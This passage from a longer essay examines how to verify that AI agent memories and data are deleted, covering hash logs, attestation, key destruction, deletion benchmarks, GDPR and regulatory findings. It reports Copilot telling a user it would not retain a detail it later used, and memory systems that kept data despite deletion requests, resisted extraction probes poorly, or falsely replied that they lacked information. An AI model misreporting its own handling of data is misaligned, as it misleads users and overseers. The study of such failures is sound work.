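The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that the third receipt is in the log, it supplies h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and anyone who has the receipt can recompute the root. For a log of a million receipts, this proof takes only 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. Public logs of website certificates work this way. An operator could still show different logs to different people, so readers have to compare roots.

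Such a log would help the auditor who asks about the refund limit. If the shop published a root on 1 June, it could later prove that the new directive existed by that date. The log is much less useful to the customer with the door code, because a copy the software never recorded leaves no gap in the chain of hashes.

Hardware attestation deals with another doubt, which is whether the operator ran the deletion program at all. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area of memory and sign a statement about it with a key built into the chip. The outsider first sends a random number, called a nonce, so that the operator can't reuse an old statement. The chip then returns

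quote = Sign(H(program), nonce, H(result)).

If the hash matches a program the outsider has inspected, and the chip is sound, that program produced the result. The operator can't substitute one that issues receipts without deleting anything. But the isolated program can read only the storage that the surrounding machine gives it. Someone could copy the storage before the deletion and restore the old version later undetected, unless a hardware counter reveals that it is out of date.

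None of this evidence can rule out a copy that the memory software doesn't track. Suppose that in May an employee copied the directive s to a laptop that is on nobody's list. The memory software runs exactly as it would have without that copy, so it produces the same receipt, log entry and hardware quote, and an outsider can't tell from them whether the copy exists. This is why Garg and colleagues had to assume an honest data collector.

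### Proof that a key is gone

Ameur and colleagues argue that an operator who destroys a key can state that "no key exists, anywhere" that decrypts the forgotten message or anything derived from it, which is a stronger statement than a receipt. If the laptop holds only an encrypted copy of the store, destroying the key makes that copy unreadable too, even though nobody knew about it.

But the laptop might also hold the key. The operator then has to prove that nobody copied the key, which is the same kind of claim as before but about much less data. In LinEra, the secret fits in one small file, whereas the memories may be spread across databases, indexes and backups. A hardware security module could generate the key, prevent its export and attest to both. With an ordinary key file, an outsider again has to trust the operator.

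Ameur and colleagues also write that the guarantee holds against the operator after the fact. That is true only if the operator couldn't have copied the old key or the decrypted text. For example, an employee who pasted a summary into a training document made a plaintext copy that no key controls. The operator therefore needs both proof that it destroyed the key and deletion receipts for the plaintext copies it knows about.

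### Asking an agent to forget

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents carry out users' deletion requests. Its benchmark, BEMULA, contains 50 conversations between invented users and an assistant, spread over 746 sessions. The longest conversation has about 3,500 turns. The users make 135 requests to forget something, which fall into six types. Five of these target a single fact, several facts, a whole category such as medical history, a period of time, or an unstated conclusion that follows from other facts. In the sixth, the user replaces an old value with a new one.

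Each conversation has a second version in which small talk replaces the deletion requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembers that fact in the second version, so a system that never stored the fact gets no credit. The researchers also ask about facts that should have survived, check whether the system can learn a new fact of the same kind, and try to extract the old fact with five methods, including role play and yes-or-no guesses. Every question starts in a fresh session, so the system has to answer from memory.

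The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna. "Full context" means that the model had the whole conversation in its prompt and no separate memory.

| System | Remembered the fact in the twin | Forgot on request | Kept other facts | Resisted extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 84.4% | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% |
| Plain retrieval of messages | 75.9% | 14.7% | 67.3% | 12.9% |
| LangMem | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
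| mem0 | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
| A-MEM | 80.4% | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| LightMem | 92.9% | 17.9% | 88.0% | 18.0% |
| SimpleMem | 93.3% | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% |

A request passes only if the system correctly answers every question about it and every question about the facts that the conversation should have preserved. None of the 135 requests passed with GPT-5.6-Luna or the older Qwen3-32B. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, LangMem passed two, while SimpleMem and full context passed one each. A request about a single fact involves about eleven questions, so a system that independently got each one right 90% of the time would pass only 31% of such requests. But the individual scores in the table are also low, so the strict standard explains only part of the failure.

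In most systems, the deletion request never changed what was stored. Plain retrieval has no way to delete anything, so it stored the request as one more message. When mem0 failed, its answers usually stated the unwanted value word for word. Other systems removed or withheld too much. LangMem with GPT-5.6-Luna deleted a street address that nobody had asked it to forget. When DeepSeek had the full conversation, it failed to preserve a fact 81 times, and in 66 of those cases it simply replied that it didn't have the information.

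Replacement requests, which are the closest to a change in the refund limit, went much better. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value was still in memory, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of attempts to extract it. An agent could likewise answer with a new limit while still having access to the old one.

An AI judge graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades on 98 of 100 sampled items. The conversations all came from one automated process, and Xie and colleagues didn't test caches, logs or outside services. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) introduces another benchmark, AUBench, which addresses one of these gaps by testing whether an agent can get deleted information back through its tools, as well as from its memory or weights. It compares the agent with one that has only the information it should have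 kept. In the shop, an agent could lose the $500 figure from memory and then find it on an old help page.

### Giving the memory software a direct command

Yang's benchmark, ForgetEval, sends the memory software a command directly, without a conversation, to replace, release or purge a fact, and then runs a search. A case passes if the top ten results contain every required string and none of the forbidden ones. The 1,000 cases, which Yang wrote from templates, cover replacing a fact, retiring one that has expired, forgetting everything about a person, deleting by identifier, and following a chain of updates to the latest value.

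| System | Template cases passed (of 1,000) | Difficult cases passed (of 385) |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph's in-memory store | 99.5% | 62.9% |
| Lethe (Yang's own system) | 99.3% | 63.4% |
| mem0 | 88.8% | 68.3% |
| MemPalace | 0% | 0% |

MemPalace scores zero because it is designed to keep everything. Letting a language model interpret each deletion command raised Lethe's and the LangGraph store's scores on the difficult cases to between 91.7% and 93.2%. The whole run cost about $0.17, but each case took 2.3 seconds, compared with less than 0.2 seconds without the model.

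Those scores may be somewhat too high. A language model drafted 253 of the 385 difficult cases, and the same model interpreted the commands. Yang found that the model helped even more on the cases people wrote by hand, which suggests that it wasn't just recognising its own work. But on 77 cases from four outside contributors who knew only the categories, pass rates fell to between 28% and 51%. The scoring also doesn't check for paraphrases, so "small refunds do not need sign-off" would pass as long as the figure was gone.

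When given a command, mem0 passed 88.8% of Yang's template cases, but it forgot only 8.5% of the facts in BEMULA when a user asked in conversation. The two tests used different versions of the task and different models. Islam and colleagues also gave every system they tested an explicit deletion command, so none had to notice the request in conversation. Some of the failure in BEMULA therefore comes from software that doesn't turn a request into an operation. An operator can avoid that kind of failure by calling the delete function directly.

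### ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

Users of consumer assistants can't inspect the store, so they rely on the company's controls and the assistant's statements. Ohrimenko showed how both can mislead. After she asked ChatGPT to forget a fact she had told it, the fact reappeared in the next exchange. Copilot removed a sensitive detail from its saved memories and stated that it wouldn't retain it, but later referred to the detail because the chat history still contained it. Her third example was the Paris conversation on Gemini, where the model's other replies still revealed the city.

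These are single examples and don't show how often such failures happen. The companies acknowledged her reports, and the failures match the controls she describes. ChatGPT users could delete a whole conversation but not one message in it, and removing an item from the memory summary didn't remove it from the chat. Gemini let users delete single messages, but not everything the model had written based on them.

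Jarin and colleagues measured how often chatbots revealed deleted details, and found that the rate depended on the form of the question. After deleting every chat and saved memory, they asked about each planted detail directly and also indirectly, for example by setting a task that required it. In the accounts whose planted text had no phrases such as "remember this", Gemini revealed nothing when asked directly but gave the detail in 2.9% of answers to indirect questions. ChatGPT gave it less often when asked indirectly (in 6.4% of answers) than when asked directly. No single form of question is therefore enough to confirm a deletion.

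The ranking of the companies isn't very reliable. The study used two invented users and free accounts. Copilot's rate for direct questions was 23.8% in one set of accounts and 1.9% in the other, although it had stored more details in the second. The study doesn't explain the drop.

The memory page may also show a user much less than the assistant has. After Jarin and colleagues deleted only the chats, Gemini and Copilot displayed no saved details in one set of accounts, but specific questions revealed 30% and 35% of the 83 planted details, respectively. A receipt that covered only what the page displayed would have listed nothing. The researchers recommend that regulators require companies to disclose any user information that can influence an agent and to ensure that deleted information no longer affects its answers or tool calls.

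### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". The right applies only on certain grounds:

- the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose
- the person has withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis
- the person has successfully objected to the use of the data, or objects to direct marketing
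- the company used the data unlawfully
- another law requires erasure
- the company collected the data from a child, with consent, for an online service

A company can refuse an erasure request if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving and research in the public interest, or legal claims. The regulation also requires companies to be able to show that they comply with its principles, which is one reason to keep deletion receipts.

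Suppose Alice, who received the $320 refund in April, asks the shop to erase her data. Tax law may well require the shop to keep the payment in its accounts, and the exception for legal obligations would then cover that record. It wouldn't obviously cover a second copy in the agent's memory, where the agent could use the approval as a precedent for other customers, so the shop would have to assess each copy by its purpose.

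Courts can also order a company to keep what its users have deleted. In May 2025, the judge handling evidence in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted. OpenAI normally erased user-deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered most consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise. The duty to keep newly deleted logs ended on 26 September 2025, though logs already saved under the order remained.

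A user who deleted a chat that summer would have seen it disappear from her account while OpenAI kept the text in separate storage. A receipt for removal from the account would have been correct, and a claim that the text no longer existed would have been false. An honest receipt therefore needs a field for legal holds. (The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or national law, so for European users a company facing a US order would need another justification, such as the exception for legal claims.)

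### What regulators and researchers have found

In March 2025, 32 data protection authorities began the largest official review so far of how organisations handle erasure requests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates these authorities, published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). The authorities received questionnaire answers from 764 organisations and judged their overall compliance to be "average".

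They found seven recurring problems. Some organisations had no documented procedure for erasure requests, trained their staff poorly or told people too little about their rights. Others misapplied the exceptions or had trouble deciding how long to keep data. Organisations also struggled to delete data from backups, and some used weak anonymisation instead of deletion. The board is considering guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups, so operators can't yet be sure how soon the law requires them to delete data from backups.

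The review doesn't give a failure rate for deletion. Most of its evidence is organisations' own answers, and nobody planted data to check whether it was deleted. Only nine authorities used formal investigations, and each examined three to nine organisations. Each authority chose which organisations to contact, and some wrote to thousands. Organisations that handle requests badly were probably less likely to answer, so actual compliance may be worse than average.

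Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, avoided that problem in a 2025 study by sending requests themselves to all 543 data brokers (companies that trade in information about people they don't deal with directly) then registered in California. More than 40% of the brokers never replied. The researchers had asked brokers to show them their data, not delete it, but a broker that ignores one kind of request seems unlikely to handle the other well. Since August 2026, registered brokers have had to collect deletion requests from a single state platform, and from 2028 they will face independent audits every three years.

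Companies with the means to delete data properly also miss copies. In 2020, engineers at Facebook (now Meta) described DELF, a framework for deletion in social networks. Programmers label each link between types of data with a rule. If a user deletes a photo, for example, the rule might delete its comments too, leave them alone, or delete them once nothing else refers to them. DELF checks the labels in the code and against what happens in use, and suggests corrections. It keeps a temporary record so that engineers can reverse a mistaken deletion.

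After deploying DELF in three social networks, the engineers found and corrected thousands of places where earlier code had failed to delete data, along with dozens of mistakes in the rules. They also used the temporary record to restore data after tens of incidents. Without a denominator, these figures don't give an error rate, but they show that skilled programmers often forget copies when they have to list each one by hand. Meta's later work on data lineage addresses flows between systems, which labels on data types don't cover. All of this helps the company check itself, but outsiders can't verify any of it.

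Regulators have occasionally ordered companies to delete both personal data and what they built from it. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts, but according to the US Federal Trade Commission it kept them indefinitely. In 2021 the Commission ordered the company to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' images. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, so the order relied on the threat of prosecution rather than on technical proof. Similar orders followed for the weight-loss company WW in 2022 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023.

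These orders treat a model as a derived artifact, much as a lineage graph treats a summary. The UK regulator takes a similar view in draft guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues, warning that it may not be possible to erase data from a model without retraining or deleting the model. If a company rents a commercial model, the provider would have to comply with such an order.

### From personal data to a refund limit

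Most of this evidence concerns a different kind of request, because a refund limit isn't personal data and nobody has a legal right to have it erased. Some of the failures arise because a ChatGPT user has to get an assistant to delete something from a store she can't see. The shop's operator can issue the command directly, read the store afterwards and rebuild the agent if necessary, so the results from BEMULA and the consumer assistants probably overstate how often an operator's change would fail at the first step.

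Copies can be missed no matter who requests the deletion. Facebook's programmers had full access to their systems and still missed thousands of deletions, even though people had defined the types of data in advance. An agent writes summaries and procedures that nobody planned, which makes it harder to list every copy. Restoring a backup can also bring back an old directive or an erased door code.

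The tests of personal data also use facts that are easy to recognise, such as an address or a diagnosis. An agent that never prints "$500" could still apply the old limit, and neither ForgetEval's string matching nor BEMULA's questions would necessarily reveal that. Those tests also count a stored old value as a failure, though the shop may need to keep it to explain April's refunds. BEMULA's replacement requests are the best available comparison, but their scores measure which value the system reports when asked, and no test in the benchmark has the agent decide on a $150 refund.
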